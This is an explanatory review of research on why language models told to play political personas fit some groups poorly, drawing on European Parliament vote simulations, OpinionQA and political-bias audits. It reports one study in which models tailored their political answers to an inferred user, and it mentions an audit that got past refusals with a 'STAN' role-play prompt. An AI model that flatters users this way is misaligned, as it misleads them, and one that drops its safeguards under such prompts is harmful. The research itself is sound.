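# Why language models represent some political groups poorly when told to speak for them

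## Personas, default leanings and the groups of the European Parliament

A user can tell a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to answer as somebody else, such as a conservative voter or a member of a far-right party. Pollsters and political scientists have started to use these answers alongside those of real people, and sometimes in place of them. Several research teams have found that the match between the two is poorest for groups whose views are far from those a model expresses when it has no assigned role.

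In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had four large language models (LLMs) play 710 members of the Parliament, the European Union's elected assembly, and predict each member's votes on 47 proposals from 2024. The paper appeared in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. In Appendix B, which breaks the results down by political group, they make the claim examined here, that personas "can influence the voting behavior of LLMs" but "cannot achieve high prediction performance" for groups "with which the base model is not well aligned".

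That sentence combines claims that need separate evidence. Suppose that 90% of a group's members oppose a proposal. A model opposes it in 5% of runs when it has no assigned persona, and in 60% when told to answer as a member of the group. The persona changes the model's answers a great deal, but the fit, meaning the match between those answers and the real members' positions, is still poor. These figures don't explain the remaining 30-point gap. The model's usual political leaning may be limiting the change, but the training text may also contain little about the group, or the prompt may describe it badly. Any study therefore raises three questions: how well the model ends up fitting the group, how much the persona changed its answers, and whether its usual leaning causes the remaining misfit.

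### From text prediction to an assistant

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a network what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "massive amounts of diverse data", and the network learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. In an example from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stage of training, a pretrained model given a quiz question may respond with another, "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text.

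The second stage turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers first train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. They then have people, or another model standing in for them, judge which of two answers from the model is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred kind. The best-known version of this step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, compares the pretrained and tuned versions of one small open model, Ministral 3B, on the same prompt. The pretrained version treated the instruction as text to complete, while the tuned version responded to it.

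*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that tuning, the second stage of training, produces a different model rather than putting a filter over the old one, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. The paper adds that the old model was not neutral either, since pretraining data carry their own norms and omissions. A political leaning can therefore enter at either stage, and researchers have to test the model before and after tuning to find out which stage produced it.

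### Persona prompts and their uses

A persona prompt is text that tells a model to answer as a particular person or as a member of a group. One prompt by Kreutner and colleagues describes Charles Goerens as a male politician aged 71, born in Ettelbruck, who represents Luxembourg and belongs to the Parti démocratique and the Renew Europe Group. The prompt then includes speeches from the debate on a proposal, without the speakers' names or groups, followed by an instruction to vote for, vote against or abstain. Only the prompt changes, and the model is not retrained.

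The wording of persona prompts varies a good deal between studies. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types, which combine a way of assigning the role ("You are a...", "Think of a...", or a mock interview) with a way of conveying the group (an explicit label, a structured description, or a name such as Ms. Garcia). *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) describes personas of 70 to 250 words, written in the second person with phrases such as "You believe...", so that the model answers as the persona instead of talking about it. Small changes like these can alter the answers, so a poor fit under one prompt may reflect the prompt's wording as well as the model.

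Opinion research is the most visible use of AI personas. The New Statesman (2026) reported on Aaru, a New York start-up that uses them to predict election results and turnout. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses that had come from Aaru's simulation, not from respondents. Gallup, the polling company, has been comparing simulated respondents with its real panel, and found the early results for the general population close enough to justify more work. The general population is easier to simulate than a political group, because a simulation can come near the national average while misrepresenting a party whose supporters make up a tenth of the population.

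Political scientists hope to use personas to study legislatures and parties where interviews or past voting records are hard to obtain. Makers of personalised assistants face a related problem. Their models have to adapt answers to the user instead of speaking for them, but both tasks rely on assumptions about what people of a given description are like. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) examines this problem through cues about a user's gender, ethnicity or age, such as a user mentioning that they are 27.

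### Two meanings of "base model"

Many technical writers use "base model" for a model that has only been through pretraining. The International AI Safety Report uses the term this way, and so do Kreutner and colleagues when they review earlier research and write that models tuned on human feedback show a larger political bias than base models. In their discussion and appendix B, however, they use it for the model as it behaves with no persona. All four models in the study were "Instruct" versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so they had already been through the second stage of training. The no-persona condition used the stock instruction "You are a helpful assistant."

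Other papers also use the word "base" loosely. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) uses "base model" for whichever model underlies its simulated debaters, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses "base" for the state with no persona.

Readers who take the term in its technical sense will think the claim is about a group's distance from a raw text predictor, which Kreutner and colleagues did not run. Here, *pretrained model* means a model trained only to continue text, and *feedback-tuned model* means one trained further on instructions and on judgements of its answers. The *default model* is the model answering with no persona set. Its *default leaning* is the set of political positions closest to those answers, which in most opinion surveys is left of centre. The claim is that persona prompts predict votes poorly for groups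 far from the default model. The models tested are from 2024 and several generations old, so the claim needs fresh evidence before anyone extends it to current ones.

### Four things a study may test

Studies of political personas define success in different ways, and a good score on one test is weak evidence of how well a model would do on another.

Some researchers try to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measures how closely a model does this. For each question, it adds up the differences between the group's share and the model's share for each possible answer, ignoring their signs, and halves the total. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a question and the model splits 90 to 10, the distance is (0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3. A perfect match scores 0. A model that always gave the group's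 most common answer would score badly on this measure, although no single answer would seem untypical of the group.

Kreutner and colleagues predicted individual votes, which differs from predicting a group's overall split because each case has a single correct outcome. A model could get the split exactly right and still assign the dissenting votes to the wrong members.

A researcher can also ask a model for a party's known position without role-play. In *Llama meets EU*, Chalkidis and Brandl (2024) gave Llama Chat the name of a national party, such as Germany's Die Linke, and asked whether that party would agree with statements from "EU and I", a 22-item questionnaire that helps voters find a party close to them. The questionnaire's makers had recorded each party's answers, so the researchers could check the model's answers against them. *Polistemics* (2026) cites several such evaluations,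 which are relevant to whether voters can trust a chatbot to tell them what a party stands for.

Finally, a study may test whether a model keeps its position when somebody argues with it. A simulated politician that starts with the correct view but drops it after two replies is of little use in a simulated debate, even if it did well on a questionnaire.

Appendix B covers predictions of individual votes, added up by group. Its phrase "similar to previous research" refers to a 2024 paper by Ilias Chalkidis on language models as voting assistants, which tested whether models reproduce party positions. Because the two tasks differ, one finding does not replicate the other, though they may well have a common cause.

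The debates that Taubenfeld and colleagues ran show how much these abilities can differ. Each simulated Republican had a background story that included Republican positions on four disputed subjects, including climate change. The model received the story again before every reply, so it always had this information. Yet during a debate, the Republicans' 0-to-10 ratings of how serious the problem was moved towards those of an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". They moved in the same direction even when that agent was absent.

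Meister and colleagues found a simpler case of the same gap with a biased coin. They told models the probability of heads, but the probabilities the models gave to "heads" and "tails" as the next token were far from the stated figure. Models did much better when asked to write down the probability or a series of 30 flips. On opinion questions, too, all five models they compared described a group's spread of answers more accurately than they sampled from it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a wider gap for 30 classic social experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when it judged the direction of an effect directly and 0.453 when simulated participants had to produce the effect. Some of that drop comes from participants reacting to one another, so it is less relevant to a single persona casting a single vote.

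### The political groups, 2019 to 2024

Members of the European Parliament win their seats through national parties, and most of those parties join a cross-national alliance, called a political group. The 2019–2024 Parliament had seven. The table lists them in the left-to-right order that Kreutner and colleagues use, with names from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Proportion of Members in each political group* (2024). The seat numbers and the index of agreement, which measures how similarly a group's members voted, come from Bernard and Corlin (2024), in *Review of the 9th Legislature of the European Parliament*.

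| Group | Short name | Description | Seats, May 2024 | Index of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Left in the European Parliament | GUE/NGL | Left-wing | 37 | 81% |
| Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats | S&D | Social-democratic | 140 | 87% |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens/EFA | Green and left-wing | 72 | 91% |
| Renew Europe | Renew | Liberal, centrist and pro-European | 102 | 84% |
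| European People's Party | EPP | Centre-right | 177 | 83% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | ECR | Conservative and nationalist | 68 | 75% |
| Identity and Democracy | ID | Far-right | 59 | 60% |

Another 50 members belonged to no group. The groups changed after the June 2024 election. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Size of political groups in the European Parliament* (2024) no longer lists ID, and lists two new groups, Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations.

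The last column shows that ID members voted alike much less often than Greens did, so knowing that someone belongs to ID is less useful for predicting their vote. This could explain poor predictions regardless of a model's leaning.

Kreutner and colleagues caution that their order "does not strictly hold true for all issues", and voting records support this. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Latent Euclidean Embedding from Relational Data*, used the votes of 867 members to build a map that places members close to the proposals they supported. Two dimensions captured the main structure, and the researchers interpret them as attitude to European integration and left against right. GUE/NGL and ECR have almost the same average position on integration (-0.62 and -0.60) but are far apart on the left–right dimension (-0.92 and 0.78). Rosalino, Curado and Pinheiro (2025), in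 *Multi-polarization during the 9th European Parliament*, found that alliances shifted with the subject, and that on the future of the Union the split between supporters and critics of integration cut across economic left and right.

A group's distance from the default model therefore depends on what a researcher measures. GUE/NGL is on the left, as default models mostly are in opinion surveys, yet it was among the three groups whose votes the models predicted worst. When the Parliament voted in 2024 on deepening EU integration ahead of enlargement, GUE/NGL, ECR and ID opposed the proposal, while the four groups that sit between GUE/NGL and ECR supported it. A model that supports such a proposal by default disagrees with GUE/NGL on that vote as much as it does with the far-right ID.

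## Opinion surveys of models that are given no persona

To measure how far a political group's opinions are from a default model's, a researcher needs both to answer the same questions, and opinion polls supply the group's answers. In 2023 a team from Stanford and Columbia put poll questions to language models and compared their answers with the public's. Much of the later research on the political leaning of models either uses this method or criticises it.

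In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Subjects include guns, abortion, race, driverless cars and whether people trust their spouse with money. Pew recruits its panel of about 10,000 Americans from a random sample of postal addresses and records details such as age, income, religion and party, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered.

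The researchers put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them pretrained and five feedback-tuned. The prompt contained only the question and its lettered options. They recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as the next token, rather than having it write a reply, and rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1. If a model gave A a probability of 0.3, B 0.1 and the other letters almost zero, its answer counted as 75% A and 25% B. This method gives a spread of opinion from one query, and it works even for a pretrained model that would not reliably answer a question in its own words.

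### How the alignment score works

Each question then had two distributions of answers, the group's and the model's. Santurkar and colleagues compared them with the Wasserstein distance, which places the options on a line and measures how far answers must move, at minimum, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by three options adds 0.3. Order matters because survey options often run from "A great deal" to "Not at all". If everybody in a group chose "A great deal", a model that always chose "A fair amount" would be closer to them than one that always chose "Not at all". The measure that Meister and colleagues used ignores order, so both models would get the same score.

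The alignment score for a question is 1 − W / (N − 1), where W is the distance and N is the number of options, not counting any option to refuse. Since N − 1 is the largest possible distance, the score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers averaged the score over all the questions.

Suppose a group's answers to a four-option question are split 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a model's are split 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. The running totals over the first three options are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 for the group, and 0, 0 and 0.1 for the model. The gaps between these totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, which add up to a distance of 1.9. The score is therefore 1 − 1.9 / 3, or about 0.37.

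A model can score high without any information about the people it is compared with. For the same group, a model that gave each option 0.25 would score 0.83, while one that put everything on the first option, the group's most common answer, would score only 0.67. The score therefore favors models that spread probability across the options, which may be why ada, the smallest of the pretrained models, came closer than the much larger davinci to respondents of every ideology. For a single model, differences in score between groups are easier to interpret than the level of the scores.

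### Pretrained and feedback-tuned models

The table gives some of the scores by political ideology. The first and third models are pretrained, and each has a feedback-tuned model from the same company to its right.

| Respondents | j1-grande (AI21) | j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | davinci (OpenAI) | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.805 | 0.778 | 0.772 | 0.661 |
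| Conservative | 0.800 | 0.780 | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.786 | 0.788 | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.768 | 0.711 |

Davinci was about equally close to both ends of the political spectrum, scoring 0.772 for very conservative respondents and 0.768 for very liberal ones. Text-davinci-003 was further from both, at 0.661 and 0.711, and the drop was almost twice as large for very conservative respondents as for very liberal ones. Davinci also fitted people earning under $30,000 better than those earning $100,000 or more, while text-davinci-003 fitted the richer group better.

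Santurkar and colleagues describe AI21's tuned model as similar to the pretrained ones, and its scores changed much less. They still changed in the same direction, since j1-grande was closer to very conservative respondents and its tuned counterpart was very slightly closer to very liberal ones. Neither pair is a controlled comparison, because the companies published too little about their training to show that tuning was the only difference.

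OpenAI's tuned models best fitted groups that resemble the people the company hired to judge answers for InstructGPT, an earlier model. Those workers were mostly young, many had a college degree, and almost none were 65 or older. OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models, so the researchers note the resemblance but do not conclude that the workers caused the shift.

All nine models matched some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, the widowed, and those who attend religious services often. Feedback tuning cannot fully explain this, because the pretrained models also matched these groups poorly. Older people may have written less of the text that models learn from. Telling a model which group to speak for raised most scores slightly but did not remove the differences between groups.

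Santurkar and colleagues also compared the models' scores with scores for groups of people. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change.

An average over all subjects also hides differences between topics. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion. Across traits such as ideology, education and income, the group it matched best overall was also its best match on only 58% of topics. A model that leans one way by default may therefore lean the other way on a particular question.

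### One answer per question

Text-davinci-003 scored lower than davinci even among liberals, whose views its answers seemed to favour, because it gave one option a probability above 0.99 on most questions. For example, its answers expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, although real Democrats were more divided.

To see whose opinions the model's answers most resembled, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's distribution until its most common answer dominated, and repeated the comparison on contentious topics. The model's answers were close to the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates, which means they reflected the typical liberal view but not the disagreement among liberals.

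A low alignment score can therefore come from the model's leaning, from its collapse onto one answer, or from both. Collapse matters a lot to a pollster who wants to know how divided a group is. It matters less for predicting votes, because assuming that every member follows the group line works well for a group as united as the Greens in the European Parliament, though not for Identity and Democracy.

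### Default leanings in 2025 and 2026

The nine models in OpinionQA are long out of date. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) came closest to repeating the study with newer ones. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, they gave 1,540 of the same kind of Pew questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. With no persona and no information about the user, each model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. All six also scored left of centre on two political quizzes.

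Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had 26 models take three ideology questionnaires ten times each. On the best known, the Political Compass Test, 25 of the 26 scored as left-libertarian, meaning left on economics and permissive on social questions. The exception, Cohere's Command R, was also left of centre on economics but slightly authoritarian. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was close to the centre on economics here and slightly to the right in the other two questionnaires. The Political Compass Test has flaws, and its coordinates do not show how far a model is from real voters, since no sample of people took the test alongside the models.

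An earlier and larger audit gives a more mixed picture. In *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 43 models from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East about divisive American subjects such as abortion and immigration. They put each question to each model ten times and classed the answers as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral. The score is the Democratic share minus the Republican share, multiplied by 1 − H / log₂ 3, where H is the entropy of the three shares, a measure of how mixed the answers are. A model that gives eight pro-Democrat answers, one pro-Republican and one neutral has a difference in shares of 0.7 and a score of about 0.29.

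The 41 models with a usable score came out between April 2023 and September 2024. Ten scored above 0.4, which the researchers call left-leaning, 19 scored between 0 and 0.4 (centre-left), and 12 scored just below 0 (centre-right). None scored below −0.4. Centre-right was the most common class among American models, with seven out of 16. A score near 0 can come from consistently neutral answers or from left-leaning and right-leaning answers that cancel out, so some of the models near 0 may have no stable position.

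Refusals complicate the result too. On average the models answered 66% of the time, and the closed commercial ones only 45%. When a model refused, Peng and colleagues tried again with a prompt that told it to pretend to be "STAN", a character free of its usual rules. This means some answers came from a kind of persona, which the study was designed to avoid, although most models gave very similar answers with and without it.

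The two kinds of audit also produced different results on whether a model's size is related to its political leaning. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in 14 languages and found that larger ones gave more left-libertarian answers. Peng and colleagues found no significant link between size and leaning.

In *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues gave 31 models 17 questions from a national German survey of environmental attitudes, which 2,552 people had answered in 2024. Seven questions measure emotional concern, and ten measure how people judge environmental problems. Nineteen models scored greener than the average German on both measures, and four scored less green on both. However, 22 of the 31 were within one standard deviation of the average, a range that covers about two-thirds of the public.

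The result also depends on the question. When Kunkel and colleagues asked what emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost, most models gave answers between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros per tonne.

Together, these audits are evidence that models with no persona usually lean left of centre. The lean is stronger on questions that divide parties, and its size varies between models. The audits are weaker evidence about how far a model is from any particular group, because that distance also depends on the issue.

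### Whether models answer to suit the auditor

Törnberg and Schimmel reproduced the left-leaning result to question what it means. Language models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answers they seem to want. A survey question asked without a persona may still suggest a particular kind of user, such as an academic, and the model may be tailoring its answers to please that person.

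The test used the 500 Pew questions with the largest gap between the parties. Some were asked with an added opening sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The six models were closer to Democrats on 70–77% of the questions without an added sentence, but on only 14–43% with the conservative one. A matching sentence from a "progressive Democrat" raised the figure only to 85–93%. Measured as a change in distance from the parties' real answers, the shift to the right was about eight times the shift to the left.

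For the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers then asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. With no information about that person, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. They named it 87% of the time for a progressive and 19% for a conservative. In a separate test with open answers, 94% of the descriptions of the likely user mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

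There are reasons to doubt that this explains most of the leaning, some of them in the study's own data. A user who claimed to be a university researcher got almost the same answers as one who gave no identity, which fits the theory, but so did a user who claimed to be a student doing civics homework. Claiming to be an "ordinary American" or a retiree moved the answers to the right by only 0.035 and 0.032, compared with 0.47 for claiming to be a conservative Republican. If the leaning came mainly from tailoring answers to academics, claiming to be a retiree should have made more difference. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that the leaning is real under the usual conditions and do not show that it would disappear under a neutral prompt.

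The key sentence is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" describes the user, but a model could take it as a request for a conservative Republican's view, which would make the experiment close to a persona prompt. The researchers reply that the models expected a Democratic answer even when nobody had given them an identity. But the models had to name the user's preferred answer and their own in the same reply, so a model that leans left might have assumed that the user does too.

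Their second reply is that the models that started furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. They argue that a model committed to its views would have resisted. But if the conservative sentence brought all six models to roughly the same place, those that started further left would have moved further whatever the reason. Six models are also very few for a correlation.

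Whichever reading is right, a prompt can shift the default leaning. One sentence moved GPT-5's answers from closer to Democrats on most of these questions to closer to Republicans on about 85% of them. This is little evidence that the answers matched Republican opinion well, since an answer can be closer to Republicans than to Democrats and still be some way from what Republicans told Pew.

### Forced choices and written answers

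Paul Röttger and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Most audits force a model to choose from a few options. Röttger's team found that models gave different answers when they could answer freely, and that the answers also changed with the wording of the question and the way the prompt forced a choice. On this view, a questionnaire mostly measures how a model behaves in a situation that users seldom create. Santurkar and colleagues had the same worry about OpinionQA and left open whether the leaning would appear in conversation.

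The reply from Sakhawat and colleagues addresses only the wording of the instruction. They gave seven models ten versions of it, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "Give your verdict on the following proposition". Differences between models explained 90–98% of the variation in the reported scores, and differences in wording explained less than 2%. But every version required a single answer code from the same fixed list, so the test could not show whether forcing a choice affected the answers.

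*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied much more, combining changes in language, framing, instructions, answer format and option order into 300 set-ups for eight models. Most of the models were left-libertarian on average, but the language, instructions and answer format all considerably affected their positions. The two findings are compatible, because changing the answer format can make a large difference even though swapping one polite phrase for another makes little.

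How often models refuse also depends on the set-up. In OpinionQA, which counted only the probabilities of the listed options, refusal rates were as low as 1–2%. In the Brookings Institution's *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, seven chatbots were given political quizzes, and Google's Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer. An audit that forces such a model to answer records a preference that the model's users might never see.

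Tests of written answers are the better response to Röttger's objection, and several now exist. Developers ran two of them, and they have a commercial interest in the result. A US executive order of July 2025 is meant to keep "woke" AI out of government, and companies that sell to the government have to show that their models comply.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that imitates ordinary use of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder, the test has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written from liberal, neutral and conservative points of view. Graders look for signs of bias, such as the model stating opinions as its own or covering only one side. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI found 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models. The remaining bias appeared mostly in response to emotionally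 charged prompts, and strongly liberal ones produced more of it than strongly conservative ones. A model that starts left of centre would behave this way, since a liberal prompt pushes it further from neutral and a conservative prompt first pushes it back towards the middle.

Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and checks whether the model treats them differently. It has reported political bias results for each of its models since February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported the even-handedness scores from the November 2025 version of the test: 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

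A Claude model did the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes accepted replies that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama 4's score, the lowest in the comparison, is therefore the least certain. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that Anthropic concedes there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

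A model can help both sides equally well when they ask for an essay and still choose the left-wing option whenever it has to pick one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues audited, it was the furthest towards the left-libertarian corner.

In June 2026, the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) tested how the newer models behind the main chatbots answer political questions in writing. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers. Even Grok and Arya, which their makers present as conservative alternatives, leaned left more often than not. The multiple-choice format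 therefore can't fully explain the leaning, but developers can evidently train a model to keep it out of its answers.

Röttger's objection is weaker for persona studies, because most of them, including the one on the European Parliament, also force a choice. To explain a persona's mistakes, a researcher needs to know which option the model picks without a persona when forced to choose, even if it would write a balanced essay when asked for one.

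A model's questionnaire score is a poorer guide to its performance on other tasks. Sakhawat and colleagues also had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles on a seven-point scale. The models correctly labelled 19% of the articles from far-left outlets and 2% of those from far-right ones. Yet a model's position on the questionnaires did not significantly predict its errors, and the more culturally progressive models had, if anything, a slightly smaller gap between the two extremes. The labels were assigned by outlet, so a model was marked wrong if it rated a plain news report from a far-right site as neutral. The models' leanings also varied little, with 25 of the 26 in the same quarter of the compass, so a leaning that nearly all of them share could still make far-right material harder for them to recognise.

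## Opinion surveys of models told to answer as a member of a group

A model's default leaning would matter little if a prompt could make the model express any group's views. Santurkar and colleagues tested whether prompts can do this in the second half of the OpinionQA study. They picked 22 of their 60 groups, including Democrats, Republicans, conservatives, Muslims and people earning under $30,000, and 500 questions on which these groups often disagree.

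The researchers told the models which group to speak for in three ways. One prompt contained a multiple-choice question about the trait, in Pew's wording, followed by the group's answer. Another contained a short written answer to a biographical question. The third told the model to pretend, as in "pretend you are a Democrat". For each question, the researchers kept only the alignment score from the prompt that produced answers closest to the group's real ones, then averaged these scores.

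This method overstates how well the personas match the human answers. The default model had one attempt at each question, while the persona had three, and the researchers used the human answers to pick the best one. Even if the three prompts changed the answers at random, the best of them would often beat the default. A pollster who doesn't have the human answers must choose one wording in advance and should expect a poorer fit.

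Every model except ada came closer to the groups it was told to speak for, but the gains were modest. In most cases, the scores of all the groups rose by about the same factor, so a model that had matched some groups better than others still did. The gap between groups was smallest for text-davinci-002, but no model closed it.

Suppose a model's default answers score 0.75 for fit with Democrats and 0.68 for fit with Republicans, and each persona adds 0.04. Both scores rise, to 0.79 and 0.72, but Republicans remain 0.07 behind. If the Democratic persona still added 0.04, the Republican one would have to add 0.11 to close the gap.

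An equal gain may also have little to do with the groups. Spread-out answers get a higher alignment score, so any extra text that made a model less certain would raise its score for nearly every group. A researcher can check for this by comparing the Republican persona's answers with Democrats' answers as well as Republicans'. If the persona brings the model closer to both parties, it has made the answers more like a typical survey response and not specifically more Republican.

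### Wording and model size

Santurkar and colleagues tested only three of the many possible prompt wordings. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compared nine on five newer models, using 100 OpinionQA questions and eight groups defined by race and gender. It measured fit by the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, so a lower score is better. Random answers scored 0.25.

For the best model, OLMo-2-7B, prompt wording made a small difference. The average distance was 0.12 for the two prompts that stated the group outright in a mock interview, and 0.14 for the other seven. Hinting at the group with a surname did not improve the fit. Names can also mislead a model. The surnames were common among Black Americans, but one model described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

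The choice of model made a larger difference. OLMo-2-7B, the smallest of the five, did better than two of the largest, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which did worse than random answers. Llama-3.3-70B gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases, the same collapse onto one answer that Santurkar and colleagues saw in text-davinci-003. Yet its most probable option was often the group's most common answer. OLMo-2-7B's advantage is therefore in matching how divided a group is, and a researcher who needs only the majority view might do better with Llama-3.3-70B.

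None of these groups was political, so the result may not carry over to party supporters.

### Personas that barely change the answers

A persona prompt can represent a group poorly by shifting the model's answers too little or too much. Suppose a model's average answer on a six-point scale is 3 by default, and the real group's average is 4. A persona that leaves the model at 3 and one that moves it to 5 are both one point off. A measure of fit gives them the same score, but a stronger prompt might help the first and would make the second worse.

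Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, found that personas hardly changed how three models answered commonsense questions or judged whether film reviews were positive. They tested 12 personas that combined age, gender and ethnicity, such as "a 25-year-old Caucasian male", on GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral Medium and Qwen3-32B. Agreement between the personas ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

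People from six age and ethnic groups had labelled the same items, so the models' answers could be compared with real ones. No persona significantly improved the match with its own group, and several made Qwen3's match significantly worse. Near-identical answers across personas may still be partly right here, because age and ethnicity should not divide people much on whether a film review is positive.

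Political personas had more effect in a separate test, in which the models labeled 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech while playing one of 21 single-trait personas. With Mistral Medium, personas that differed in age, gender, race, religion, education or loneliness agreed with each other at 0.83 to 0.89, but left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas agreed at only 0.57. In GPT-OSS, political personas also agreed least, at 0.81, and in Qwen3 they tied with education personas for the lowest agreement, at 0.52.

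The data do not show whether these changes were accurate, because nobody recorded the politics of the people who labelled the posts. The right-wing persona matched the human labels much better than the left-wing one in Mistral and GPT-OSS. However, all three models rated posts as more hateful than people did, and the right-wing persona did this less. It may have matched better only because it offset the default model's tendency to overrate hatefulness.

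*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) used answers from real liberals and conservatives as well as from models. The questionnaire came from moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity. People rate statements such as "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns" on a six-point scale. The human answers came from a 2009 study of volunteers, 1,174 of them liberal and 500 conservative. The researchers pooled the answers of four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

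Telling the models to answer as a liberal changed their answers a lot, lowering their average agreement by 1.67 points on purity and 1.59 on authority. Their answers then did not differ significantly from those of real liberals on purity and fairness, and were within 0.3 points on the other three concerns. When told to answer as a conservative, the models changed their answers significantly only on fairness, by 0.34 points. These answers still differed from those of real conservatives on all five concerns, by 0.44 to 0.80 points.

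This result counts against the idea that distance from the default causes a poor fit. By default, the models agreed with statements about purity and authority more than either human group did. Real liberals differed from the default by 1.70 points on purity and 1.30 on authority, and real conservatives by only 0.65 and 0.48. Even so, the models closed the gap when told to answer as liberals but not when told to answer as conservatives.

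One possible explanation is that an accurate conservative persona had to lower the models' agreement with authority and purity, while the usual association between conservatism and those values pushes agreement up. The models' default answers may also not reflect a political leaning, since the models tended to agree with statements of every kind. The conservative prompt's instruction to adopt the ideology "while not centering or emphasizing this theme" could have weakened its effect, although the liberal prompt contained the same words and moved the models' answers a long way.

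### Personas that produce stereotypes

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues also wrote 14 biographies for each side, using traits Pew had found common among liberals or conservatives. One conservative biography describes John Davidson, a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in a small Iowa town and went to work straight after high school.

These personas shifted the models' answers well past those of real conservatives. Average agreement was about 1.38 points too high on both purity and authority. The researchers measure such differences with *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers, and treat 0.8 or more as notable. Here *d* was 2.30 for purity and 2.64 for authority, the two largest differences in the study. With the liberal biographies, the models' answers were never more than 0.54 points away from those of real liberals.

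Some of the excess may be accurate. The comparison was with conservatives in general, and the 2009 volunteers had a median age of 32. An older, rural Protestant might well care more about purity and authority than the average conservative in that sample. But the excess is more than a quarter of the scale, and Smith-Vaniz and colleagues knew of no human findings that supported agreement at that level.

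The models therefore misrepresented conservatives in two ways, depending on the prompt. They barely changed their answers when given only the label, and they produced a caricature when given a life story.

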